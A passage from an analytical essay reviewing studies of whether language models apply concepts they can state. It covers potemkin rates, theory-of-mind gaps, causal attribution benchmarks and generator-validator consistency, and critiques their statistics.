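That conclusion fits some models much better than others. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself about 2% of the time but misclassified about 24% of the benchmark's examples and failed on 39% of the examples it had to write. Such rare incoherence can't account for most of its failures. On the psychological biases, it never contradicted itself about its own examples but got 41% of the Reddit questions wrong.

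One likely reason is that a model chooses its own examples in the incoherence test. It can write a textbook case of the sunk cost fallacy and recognise it later, but still fail to find the fallacy in a rambling post about a boyfriend. A model can also be coherent but wrong if it writes a bad example and then judges it correct.

In game theory, Claude 3.5's incoherence score was 1.04 (standard error 0.10), no better than guessing, although it was the best of the seven models at writing games to order. The problem may therefore be in how it judges the texts. A model that gave the same verdict on every text would also score 1, since half of the texts are meant to be non-examples. The published scores don't separate wrongly rejected examples from wrongly accepted non-examples, so they can't show whether this happened.

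### Is the "lower bound" a lower bound?

The benchmark needs human labels, but Mancoridis and colleagues also designed an automatic procedure that needs no labels beyond an existing answer key. It starts from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

1. The model answers an MMLU question. The procedure continues only if the answer is correct.
2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
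3. It answers each new question.
4. It rewrites each answer to include a subtle error.
5. In separate requests, it grades the original answers and the altered ones.

Under this procedure, the model should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones, and any other verdict counts as a potemkin. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62 (0.01). This figure is also doubled, so about 31% of the verdicts were potemkins.

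Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound. They reason that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is wrong, and either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. When a model accepts its own wrong answer, the procedure misses the misunderstanding, so the true rate should be higher than the measured one. In their example, Claude wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another's mother's grandfather. Claude answered that the two people were third cousins and then rejected that answer. The answer was right, because the two share great-great-grandparents, so the mistake was in the grading.

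The argument deals only with rejected answers, though, and half of the procedure asks whether the model accepts an altered one. Let *a* be the probability that an original answer is right and *s* the probability that an altered answer is really wrong. As before, let *A* be the rate at which the model accepts right answers and *R* the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. If the procedure grades equal numbers of original and altered answers, the share of unexpected verdicts is

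*d* = ½[*a*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *a*)*R* + *s*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *s*)*A*],

and the published rate is 2*d*.

If a model answers every question correctly and always succeeds in planting an error, *a* and *s* are both 1. The published rate is then 2 − *A* − *R*, which is twice the amount by which the model's balanced accuracy falls short of 100%. If this model accepts 95% of the right answers but detects only 55% of the planted errors, its rate is 0.50, the same as DeepSeek-R1's, even though it never misapplied a concept when answering a question. It missed errors that it had been asked to make subtle, and an expert proofreader misses some of those too. The prompt asks for errors that a person who knew the concept would notice, but nobody checked that the planted errors met this requirement.

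Other terms in the formula can also add potemkins when the model has misunderstood nothing. If the rewriting leaves the answer correct, the model is right to accept it, but the procedure counts this against the model. If a new question is ambiguous, the model may reasonably interpret it one way when answering and another way when grading. The grading prompt also requires completely correct reasoning, so a strict grader may reject a right answer over a minor flaw in the explanation.

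Even with only the original answers and clear questions, the bound applies to the share of cases in which the model makes an error in answering, grading or both, not to the rate at which it misuses a concept in a single task. For example, a model that answers correctly 85% of the time and grades correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, will reject 25.5% of its own answers, although it fails at each task only 15% of the time. At least one of the two steps goes wrong in 27.75% of cases, so the bound holds for that share. Doubling the 25.5% gives 0.51, but this doesn't mean that the model fails at least half the time.

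The 0.62 is therefore better described as measuring how unreliably models grade their own work. Mancoridis and colleagues say that it corroborates the benchmark, and it does put the seven models that took both tests in a similar order. Claude 3.5 did best on both, and Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL were in the lower half on both when the benchmark's three tasks are averaged. But the automatic rate does not match the incoherence scores well, although both depend on models judging their own text. Gemini 2.0 had the worst automatic rate, 0.86, but rarely contradicted itself in the incoherence test. Claude 3.5 had the best automatic rate, 0.36, and was among the least coherent. Part of the difference may arise because each model writes its own questions, and a model that writes harder ones or plants subtler errors will score worse.

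### What reasoning training changed

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 offer the cleanest comparison in the study, because DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model and gave R1 reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini also had reasoning training, but they are smaller and cheaper than GPT-4o, so comparing them with GPT-4o mixes several differences. They also took only the two automatic tests, so the study doesn't show how well they use concepts they can define. The table gives all the results, with standard errors in brackets, and lower scores are better.

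| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Incoherence | Automatic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning training** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.39 (0.09) | 0.52 (0.05) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.50 (0.02) |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.16 (0.03) | 0.66 (0.02) |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.66 (0.04) |
| **Without** | | | | | |
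| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.36 (0.05) | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.38 (0.02) |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 (0.05) | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.35 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 0.23 (0.08) | 0.29 (0.04) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.36 (0.02) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 (0.05) | 0.41 (0.09) | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.02) | 0.86 (0.02) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.09) | 0.36 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.03) | 0.82 (0.02) |
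| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 (0.06) | 0.62 (0.09) | 0.52 (0.05) | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.82 (0.00) |

R1 contradicted itself less than V3, by 0.09 on the doubled scale with a standard error of about 0.04, a difference that chance would rarely produce. R1 was slightly better at classifying, by 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, which could easily be chance. The two were level at generating. R1 was worse at editing, by 0.16 with a standard error of 0.07, although the true uncertainty is larger because most of the edits come in groups of ten on the same nine games concepts. R1 was also clearly worse on the automatic test, but that result is hard to interpret because each model wrote its own questions and planted its own errors.

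R1's advantage over V3 in classification varied by subject. In game theory, R1's potemkin rate was 0.18 (0.07) against V3's 0.47 (0.09), and in literature it was 0.40 (0.08) against 0.56 (0.09). On the Reddit posts, R1 did worse, at 0.82 (0.12) against 0.70 (0.11), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Without the Reddit posts, whose labels are doubtful, R1's rate falls to about 0.3 and V3's to about 0.5, and the reasoning model's advantage becomes fairly convincing.

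This pattern fits the view that reasoning training helps most where answers are easy to check. A strategy is dominant if it is better than the alternatives whatever the other players do, and a model that writes out its reasoning can check this by comparing numbers. No such comparison settles whether a worried boyfriend is cynical. The editing results fit this view less well. Software can check an edited game as easily as a classified one, yet R1 failed on 50% of its game edits and V3 on 40%. Reasoning training may have made R1 better at classifying games without making it better at editing them.

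OpenAI's reasoning models were also more coherent than GPT-4o but did worse on the automatic test. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on incoherence, compared with 0.16 for o1-mini and 0.03 for o3-mini. On the automatic test, where higher scores are worse, both reasoning models scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.46.

Reasoning training does not account for all of the gain in coherence. Without it, Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09, Qwen2-VL 0.13 and Llama 3.3 0.19, and o1-mini's 0.16 falls in the same range. GPT-4o is an outlier, so almost any other model would have looked like an improvement. The comparison between R1 and V3 is more informative, and it shows only a small gain because V3 was already fairly coherent. A few models with reasoning training are slightly more self-consistent than the best models without it, but the study contains no clear evidence that they use concepts better overall.

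### Two versions, and no test of current models

The preprint and the conference version of the study differ in a few numbers. The conference version gives the overall classification rate as 0.44 in its main table but 0.55 in its appendix. The seven models' rates average 0.55, so 0.44 is probably an error. Some incoherence scores also differ by 0.01 between the two versions. Neither version gives results for models newer than the nine in the table, though the conference version attributes its example about third cousins to Claude Sonnet 4, a later model.

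No known study has repeated the define-then-use test behind the potemkin result on models from late 2025 or 2026. Some later work comes close. *CORE* (2025) started with mathematics exercises that models had failed and asked them to describe the concept involved, such as linear independence. Most of the descriptions were accurate. This matches the potemkin pattern of correct definition and failed use, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that describes nearly every concept correctly will also do so after most of its failures, even if it rarely fails.

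*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test much like the one for incoherence. A model has to give a non-textbook example of a concept, such as the haiku or the sunk cost fallacy, and the test then measures whether a model recognises such examples as valid. Banning textbook examples removes an easy way to score well, and would be worth adding to any repeat of the incoherence test. But the test compares an example with a verdict on it, and doesn't include a definition.

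The closest evidence on current models comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tested GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek Flash on 1,244 questions whose prompts state a new meaning for a word. The two GPT models rarely had trouble applying a definition given in the prompt. A model that can follow a stated rule this reliably might avoid many potemkins by writing out its own definition before using the concept. This is a guess, because the prompts supplied the definitions and the models never had to recall one. Following a new meaning for a word may also be much easier than writing a game with exactly three Pareto-optimal outcomes.

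## Do newer models apply what they can state, and explain what they can do?

Several later studies test abilities similar to defining a concept and using it. They suggest that newer models apply somewhat more of what they can state, but the samples are small and the models compared usually differ in several ways. The comparison between the most closely matched models measured a different gap, between predicting what a system will do and saying what caused its behavior. In that comparison, reasoning training improved both abilities but widened the gap between them.

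### Knowing what Mary doesn't know

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and what they will do as a result. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether models that recognise a belief can also use it. Their main dataset, SimpleToM, has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about the story in separate prompts, each with two options:

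- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid. Was that reasonable?

Saxena and colleagues call the first question explicit and the other two applied. The gap is the model's accuracy on explicit questions minus its accuracy on applied ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Recognises the belief | Predicts the behaviour | Judges the action | Gap |
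|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% | 71.9 |
| GPT-oss (20 billion) | 100.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% | 63.6 |

Llama and GPT-oss almost never miss the first question, so their error rates on the other two are very close to their error rates when they answer the first correctly. Llama wrongly predicts the behaviour of about 71% of the characters whose ignorance it recognises.

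Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 28.9% or 3.1% means that the model systematically prefers the wrong answer. One explanation is that it answers from the reader's point of view and doesn't account for the fact that Mary can't see into the can. Saxena and colleagues found errors of this kind when they read the failures. But GPT-oss may simply lean towards negative answers. Every story is about someone who lacks a piece of information, so the right answer to the first question is always "no" and the right answer to the third is always "reasonable". A model with that tendency would score very high on the first and very low on the third. On the behaviour question, which isn't yes-or-no, GPT-oss scores only 30 points below its recognition score. Adding stories in which the character does know about the mould would help to separate the two explanations.

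The simplest method tested for recovering the lost accuracy is to remind the model of its own answer. The model answers the belief question, and that answer is added to the prompt for the other two questions. This raised the accuracy of Llama's behaviour predictions from 28.9% to 63.2% (95% confidence interval 60.4% to 66.0%). Llama therefore had much of what it needed, but failed to use it until its answer about the belief was in the prompt.

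They also tried training the model during the test. Before each question, they adjusted a small set of added parameters using an answered question about a similar situation, and they reset the parameters afterwards. This alone raised Llama's score on behaviour prediction only to 37.1%, but combining it with the reminder raised the score to 69.7%.

Accuracy on the judgement question was harder to improve. With both kinds of help, Llama rose from 26.2% to 33.7% and GPT-oss from 3.1% to 18.7%, both still far worse than guessing. Showing Llama an answered behaviour question in the prompt, without training, brought its accuracy to 66.0% on behaviour but lowered it to 14.0% on judgement. The same kind of example lowered Qwen's judgement accuracy by 29 points. Averaging the two applied questions would hide these losses.

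With the reminder and training together, the gap fell from 71.9 to 48.1 points for Llama and from 63.6 to 52.0 for GPT-oss. Qwen's fell only from 21.0 to 18.3, because its recognition improved along with everything else.

The study uses enough stories, but three small models from three developers can't isolate the effect of size or generation. The study is also a poor test of reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-oss to reason before it answers, but Saxena and colleagues chose each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options straight after the prompt, so it apparently had no chance to write anything out first. They leave open whether the gap persists in much larger models. They cite the original SimpleToM study, in which frontier models scored above 95% on beliefs, below 50% on behaviour and below 25% on judgement, so scale had not closed the gap in those models. The reminder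 helped there too, raising GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8%.

The gap also depends on the dataset. It ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points on OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, and from −7.3 to 13.7 on DynToM, in which beliefs change over five scenes. Every model got fewer than half of the explicit questions right on each dataset, so these small gaps are not evidence of competence.

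### Did the strategy gap close?

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, of which only the second has reasoning training. It uses Harold Hotelling's classic economic model, in which rival shops choose their locations and prices, and each customer weighs the price against the trouble of getting there.

Three of the eight questions required a model to infer something hidden, such as a rival's location and price from one's own daily sales. A third model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer identified the right principle (which Singh calls declarative correctness) and whether it applied that principle correctly (procedural correctness). It also rated the gap between the two.

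Singh tested the questions under five conditions, including the plain question and "principled separation", in which the model had to state general principles, derive predictions from them and only then answer. In that condition, GPT-5-mini's declarative and procedural rates were both 25.9%, and Singh writes that the gap completely closed. But the table that lists these rates also gives a gap of 14.8% for the condition, and the paper contains no formula for the gap.

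The percentages narrow down the definition. Each is a share of 27 answers, from three questions asked in three wordings, three times each. The table below converts GPT-5-mini's percentages back into counts.

| Condition | Right principle | Right execution | Difference | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 10 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Commit to principles first | 9 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Look for contradictions | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
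| Principled separation | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Attack one's own answer | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The published gap can't be the difference between the two rates, because that difference doesn't match it in any of the five rows. It also can't be the number of answers in which exactly one of the two was right. If *b* answers to the plain question got both right, then 10 + 5 − 2*b* got exactly one right. That number is always odd, but the published gap is 8.

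The most natural remaining definition of the gap is the number of answers with a right principle and a wrong execution. This is arithmetically possible in every row, including the five for GPT-4.1-mini. The judge may instead have given the gap as a separate impression, which would make the fit a coincidence, but even then the published gap isn't zero.

On this definition, GPT-5-mini stated the right principle seven times under principled separation but executed it wrongly in four of them. It also got four executions right without the right principle, so the two rates were equal even though the model often misapplied principles it had stated. When it stated the right principle, its error rate fell from 8 in 10 on the plain question to 4 in 7, a drop that chance could easily produce with so few answers. The two rates also converged partly because the model stated the right principle less often,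 seven times instead of ten.

Singh also writes that the gap tripled when GPT-5-mini was told to commit to its principles first, but the published gap is 29.6% both with and without that instruction.

Across all five conditions, the newer model, GPT-5-mini, was no better than GPT-4.1-mini at stating the right principle (36 of 135 answers, against 37) but much better at executing correctly (20 answers, against 1). Its conditional error rate was 78%, against 97% for the older model, so the gap narrowed but remained very wide. In 12 of GPT-5-mini's 20 correct executions, the judge did not credit it with the right principle, so some of the improvement in execution has little to do with applying what it could state.

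These counts come from only three questions, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. The judge's standard for execution also seems strict, since GPT-4.1-mini averaged 5.76 out of 10 on the plain versions of these questions with no execution rated correct. The author checked a quarter of the judge's ten-point scores by hand and agreed with nearly all of them, but reports no such check of the ratings for principle and execution. The models also differ in generation and probably in training data, so the improvement can't be credited to reasoning training alone.

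Reasoning didn't always help. In one of the other five questions, the models had to work out from sales data whether customers' travel costs rose in proportion to distance or to its square. GPT-4.1-mini scored 8.61 out of 10, and GPT-5-mini scored 4.22. According to Singh, the newer model ran the right diagnostic test but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Supplying the knowledge

If a model fails only because it doesn't retrieve the relevant knowledge, supplying it should fix the problem. Llama's jump on the behaviour question fits this idea, but the results on changing beliefs don't. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a correct table of what each character believed, felt and intended in every scene, then asked how those states had changed. Overall accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama, and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss, which is about the level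 of guessing. Even with the correct states supplied, the models usually failed to reason about how they changed.

Dong, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *From Execution to Capability*, gave models procedures instead of facts. They compared Qwen3.5-9B's successes and failures on scientific programming problems and distilled the differences into general instructions, such as checking array shapes and tracking values between steps, with guidance on when a rule applies and which mistakes to avoid. They then gave these instructions to Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.6-27B on SciCode, a set of 80 problems divided into 338 steps.

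| | Qwen3.5-9B without | Qwen3.5-9B with | Qwen3.6-27B without | Qwen3.6-27B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 80 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Steps solved | 29.9% | 29.6% | 42.6% | 46.5% |
| Untouched problems solved, of 30 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the small model can't turn an abstract procedure into working code. The larger model gained more, but a gain of five problems is weak evidence. Even if it solved five new ones and lost none, a change that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16. Only 30 of the problems were not used to write or select the instructions, and on those the larger model gained three and the smaller model one.

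The experiment also doesn't test whether the small model could state the procedure. Dong and colleagues define the gap by how much a procedure helps, regardless of whether a model can paraphrase it. Their two models differ in both size and generation, and they acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause because the models come from different pretraining runs.

They also had the larger model write solutions with the instructions in view, and trained the smaller model on the resulting code. The smaller model then solved 16 of the 80 problems with no instructions, compared with 11 after training on solutions the larger model had written without them. This suggests that a model can learn from worked examples of a rule that it can't follow from a description alone. But on the 30 untouched problems it solved only three, compared with two after training on the unaided solutions, and it did slightly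 worse on the individual steps of those problems than before training. Most of the gain may be specific to problems like those used in development.

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer chain of abilities in the video game Minecraft, where players can build electrical circuits from a material called redstone. A signal fades over 15 blocks, and a component called a repeater restores it but adds a delay and passes current in only one direction. The models had to build circuits that lit a given number of lamps in a given pattern, and lighting more lamps usually required knowing another quirk of the material. Eight models attempted 25 tasks eight times each through Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and use tools.

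The best, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 26.0% of attempts. Zhou and colleagues then added help in stages and treated each gain as a measure of a missing ability:

- **Spotting what one doesn't know.** Hints named a subject to investigate, such as how the signal decays, without giving the answer. Gemini rose by 26.5 points, to 52.5%.
- **Discovering it.** A second agent ran controlled experiments and recorded the results in a shared, structured notebook. This added 11.5 points, for a total of 64.0%.
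- **Applying it.** The 36.0 points still missing count as the application gap.

The last figure is a remainder, so it also includes failures caused by poor spatial reasoning, faulty code and losing track of a long task. No model solved any of the five hardest tasks even with full help, and these make up 20 of the 36 points. On the other 20 tasks, Gemini with full help succeeded 80% of the time. Some failures do look like failures to apply a known rule. In one attempt to light 32 lamps, repeaters facing the wrong way cut off 24 of them. But Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model could state that repeaters work in only one direction.

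The paper concludes that the bottleneck for frontier models is shifting from solving problems to asking the right questions. The evidence for a shift is weak. Hints added 25.0 to 26.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they added 27.0 for Qwen3-32B, the weakest model without help. The remaining gap shrank as models got stronger, from 53.5 points for Qwen3-32B to 36.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, but it was still the largest gap for every model. The split between gaps also depends on the order in which the models get help, and the paper acknowledges that the gaps overlap.

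The closest test of the effect of size compares Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-235B, from the same generation. The larger model succeeded without help in 18.5% of attempts, against 10.5% for the smaller, and its remainder was 44.5 points against 53.5. The comparison is imperfect because the larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network at each step. With 200 attempts per model, each success rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the larger Qwen3's advantage is fairly credible, but Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 (26.0% against 21.0%) is less certain. All three frontier models have since had successors, so 26.0% isn't an upper limit for current models.

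### Running a system and naming the cause

A model may also do a task well and still be unable to explain the result. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small artificial machines. Each machine is always in one of a few states, and its current state and inputs determine its output and next state.

One example is a program that manages proposed changes to software. On the first day the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the change moves to review. If either had been missing, it would have gone elsewhere, so both inputs were causes. On the second day both inputs are negative, but there is only one way out of the review state, so neither input causes anything.

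In the forward task, a model receives a machine and a series of inputs and works out each output and state. In the causal task, it also sees an output and must name the smallest set of inputs that produced it. More exactly, a set *C* of inputs is sufficient if every alternative history that matches the real one on *C* gives the same output, and minimal if no smaller part of *C* is sufficient. The prompt describes the whole machine and the test for causes, so the models don't have to recall anything.

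The table shows results on 1,500 samples. The causal score covers only steps where at least one input mattered. Precision is the share of named inputs that were causes, and recall is the share of causes that the model named.

| Model | Forward steps right | Causal steps right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.3% | 21.0% | 47.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0% | 32.1% | 65.4% | 62.3% |
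| DeepSeek V3.2, standard | 78.6% | 24.4% | 48.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, extended reasoning | 77.8% | 24.8% | 66.1% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 32.8% | 63.8% | 66.7% |

DeepSeek V3.2 with and without extended reasoning gives the cleanest comparison because only the mode differs. In standard mode, the model named nearly every true cause, along with many inputs that didn't matter. On 73.2% of steps, it named all the true causes plus extra inputs. Extended reasoning cut this to 11.1%, but the model then missed more than half of the true causes. The share of steps it got exactly right hardly changed.

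Comparing V3 with R1 tests the effect of reasoning training, provided that the V3 in this study is the release that shares R1's pretrained model. Reasoning training helped more with running the machines, which V3 already did better than naming causes. R1 beat V3 by 20.7 points at running the machines and by 11.1 at naming causes, so the gap between the two abilities grew from 54.3 to 63.9 points. The gap also grew when measured by error ratios instead of percentage points. V3 made about three times as many errors naming causes as running the machines, and R1 made about 17 times as many.

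Holzer and colleagues also report a score over all steps, including those where no input mattered. With extended reasoning, V3.2 rises from 3.7% to 79.2% on this score. The gain shows that V3.2 stopped listing irrelevant inputs, which is useful, but not that it learned to find the relevant ones. A small Llama model that they trained on general instructions, with no causal problems, scored 78.2% on all steps and 0.0% on the steps that had a cause. A model would get about that result by answering "nothing mattered" every time.

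The gap may partly reflect the difficulty of the causal task rather than a lack of understanding. Running a machine forward takes one pass, while naming causes means considering what would have happened otherwise, which is harder for anyone. With three yes-or-no inputs at each of five steps, there are 32,768 possible histories, though nobody needs to check them all. The study had no human comparison. Unreadable answers also complicate the comparison, because Holzer and colleagues gave a zero to every response their program couldn't read. With extended reasoning, V3.2 got 77.4% of the forward samples entirely right and 77.8% of the individual steps right. These figures are so close that most of its forward errors must be whole samples that failed at once, perhaps because the response was unreadable.

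Training can narrow the gap a little. On a set where every step had a cause, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.0% before fine-tuning and 12.3% after training on a mixture of TempoBench and general instructions. Training on a mixture of code and general instructions left it at 0.0%. The 12.3% score was higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 8.2% but less than half of R1's 25.9%. Holzer and colleagues take these results as evidence that causal attribution is a distinct skill that models can learn from the right data. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

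### Finding an answer and recognising it

Image puzzles test finding an answer separately from connecting it with its clues. In *Can MLLMs Decode the Creative Leap?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such puzzles from chengyu, four-character Chinese idioms. They replaced part of an idiom with something related to it by sound, meaning or culture, and had an image generator draw the replacement. In their simplest example, a picture of a physicist could stand for an apple. They made 184 images this way and added 37 puzzles drawn by people.

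Ten models had to name the idiom in each image from the picture alone, with a general hint about how such puzzles work, with a list of four candidates, and while also explaining their answer. GPT-5.5 named 35.7% of the idioms from the picture alone, 39.4% when it also had to explain its answer, 40.3% with the hint, and 87.3% with the list of candidates. Kimi-K2.6 rose from 32.6% with the picture alone to 85.5% with the list.

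Lucky guesses explain little of this. If GPT-5.5 knew the answer to some puzzles and picked at random on the others, it must have known about 83% to score 87.3%. But the wrong answer choices came from the benchmark's 84 idioms, so many may have been unrelated to the picture. A model could then choose correctly by recognizing one matching object, without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

Giving a model a list of candidate idioms changes the task. The model can check whether each idiom fits the picture, which is also what it must do to explain a known answer. Without the list, it has to search the whole language for an idiom that fits. The models seem much better at connecting a given idiom to a picture than at finding the idiom from the picture alone. In another condition, Wang and colleagues gave the models the right idiom and asked only for an explanation. They analysed this condition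 separately and left it out of the main score. A good explanation there would be weak evidence that a model could solve the puzzle, because the answer already tells it what to look for.

Even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, scored 51.6 points higher when choosing an idiom from a list than when naming it from the picture alone. The gap was slightly larger, at 56.1 points, for Gemma3n-E4B, a small Google model that named only 2.3% of the idioms unaided. Measured by errors, GPT-5.5 had the wider gap, failing about five times as often without the list as with it, while Gemma failed about twice as often. The ten models come from different developers and differ in size, generation and training, so these results can't be attributed to any one factor. With 221 images, a three-point difference between two models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 on the picture alone, could be chance.

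## Do stronger models agree with their own answers?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked "what is 7+8", but "False" when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false. Li and colleagues used this example to open their study of the consistency rate, which they call generator-validator consistency.

### One subtraction, asked twice

A generator query prompts the model to produce something, and a validator query prompts it to judge what it produced. In one example, the generator query was to give one correct and one incorrect answer to 89541 − 9374, and the model wrote 80167 and 98815. The validator query then was to judge whether the computation was true or false with one of these numbers as the answer. The model is consistent if it answers "true" for 80167 and "false" for 98815.

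Here the model also did the sum correctly, but it would have scored the same if it had given 98815 as the correct answer and then endorsed it.

Li and colleagues ran such tests in June 2023 on six tasks: arithmetic, trivia, rewriting sentences in a given style, replying harmlessly to harmful questions, changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, and staying faithful to a persona when a request conflicted with the persona's beliefs. The table gives the percentage of consistent verdicts. Guessing would give about 50%.

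| Model | Average | Style | Trivia | Arithmetic | Equation | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 79.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 77.0 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 84.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 | 52.0 |
| Alpaca-30B | 59.9 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 53.9 | 50.2 | 49.0 |

The average for Alpaca-30B, an open model, includes its score of 51.6% on harmful questions. The OpenAI models have no score on those questions because they gave the same stock reply to every one.

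GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models but only the third most consistent, entirely because of the persona task. Without that task, its consistency averages 81.8%, ahead of text-davinci-003 (79.3%) and GPT-3.5 (79.0%).

A low persona score may not mean that a model checks badly, either. In the published example, the model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment while playing an advocate of gun control. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. Asked which persona was more likely to have written this, it correctly chose the advocate of the Second Amendment, so the error was in the text it wrote. A model that always ignored the persona and always noticed that it had would score zero, even though it checked every answer correctly.

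### Scores for newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* has the most recent scores, for ten models that include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In twelve kinds of test, each model wrote something that depended on a concept and then judged what it had written. Depending on the test, it wrote examples or attributes of the concept, an answer with a sound or flawed explanation, or a new version of a multiple-choice question. In a sample of 200 items, each run five times, the models' most common verdict agreed with their own work on 83% of the items.

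The 83% agreement is about what we would expect if the models were about 91% accurate at both producing and checking answers, and their errors in the two tasks were independent. The true accuracies are unknown because the tests have no answer key, but 91% is plausible for models that averaged 90% on medical exam questions in the same study. The 83% is therefore not evidence that the two abilities draw on the same knowledge.

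Models scored well below this baseline on one test. A model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to solve it. In the medical part of the study, models chose "None of the above" only about 58% of the time. If they solve rewritten questions as well as ordinary ones, more than a third of their rewrites must have been faulty. Or they may avoid "None of the above" even when it is right.

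Newer models were not steadily more consistent. On the six tests about examples and attributes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 averaged 0.83, GPT-5.1 0.88 and GPT-5.2 0.78. In another test, each model had to write a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation and then judge the result. GPT-4o agreed with itself every time and GPT-5 only 47% of the time. GPT-5 may be worse at checking, or it may have written a partly sound explanation despite the instruction.

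The six tests about examples and attributes also have a flaw that Li and colleagues had avoided, which is that the consistent verdict is always "yes". Even when the model has written an invalid example, it is asked whether the text is an invalid example. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on all six tests. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the correction assumes guessing. The paper says more work is needed to separate agreement from a tendency to approve.

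This tendency could also explain the paper's main finding. Across nine models, the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed in earlier medical conversations with AI systems, after adjusting for exam scores. The association was fairly weak (*p* = 0.036) and disappeared within individual models (*p* = 0.66), so a model was no more prone to mistakes on the concepts it handled most consistently. In the test that contributed most, a model had to support a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge it. A model that readily accepts incomplete reasoning may also give medical advice that omits a warning.

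### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also proposed a way to raise consistency without labelled data, which they call consistency fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a set of generator queries.
2. It judges its own answers through validator queries.
3. A program discards every pair in which the answer and the verdict disagree.
4. Further training makes the original model more likely to produce the remaining answers and verdicts.
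5. The improved model generates a new set of pairs, and the process repeats.

Two rounds of training on only the consistent pairs raised Alpaca-30B's consistency from 59.9% to 93.0%, and a third raised it to 94.1%. A fairer starting point is 65.1%, the model's score before this training when it could write out its reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks. A control model trained on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, scored 63.4%, so the gain came from the filtering.

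Filtering can also make a model more accurate. Suppose that the model writes a right answer with probability *g* and judges correctly with probability *v*, with independent errors. Among the answers it approves, the share that are right is

*gv* / (*gv* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)).

If a model answers correctly 80% of the time and judges answers correctly 80% of the time, 94% of the answers it approves are correct, so it trains on much better answers than it usually writes. But this advantage depends on its errors in judging being independent of its errors in answering. If the same false belief leads the model to write a wrong answer and then approve it, the filter keeps the error and training reinforces it.

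Across the six tasks, the average quality of Alpaca's writing rose from 0.64 to 0.76 after one round and 0.77 after two, then fell to 0.74 after three, while consistency kept rising. The largest gain was on the persona task, from 0.42 to 0.84. On trivia, consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4% but accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, so the model agreed with nearly all of its answers even though about a third were wrong.

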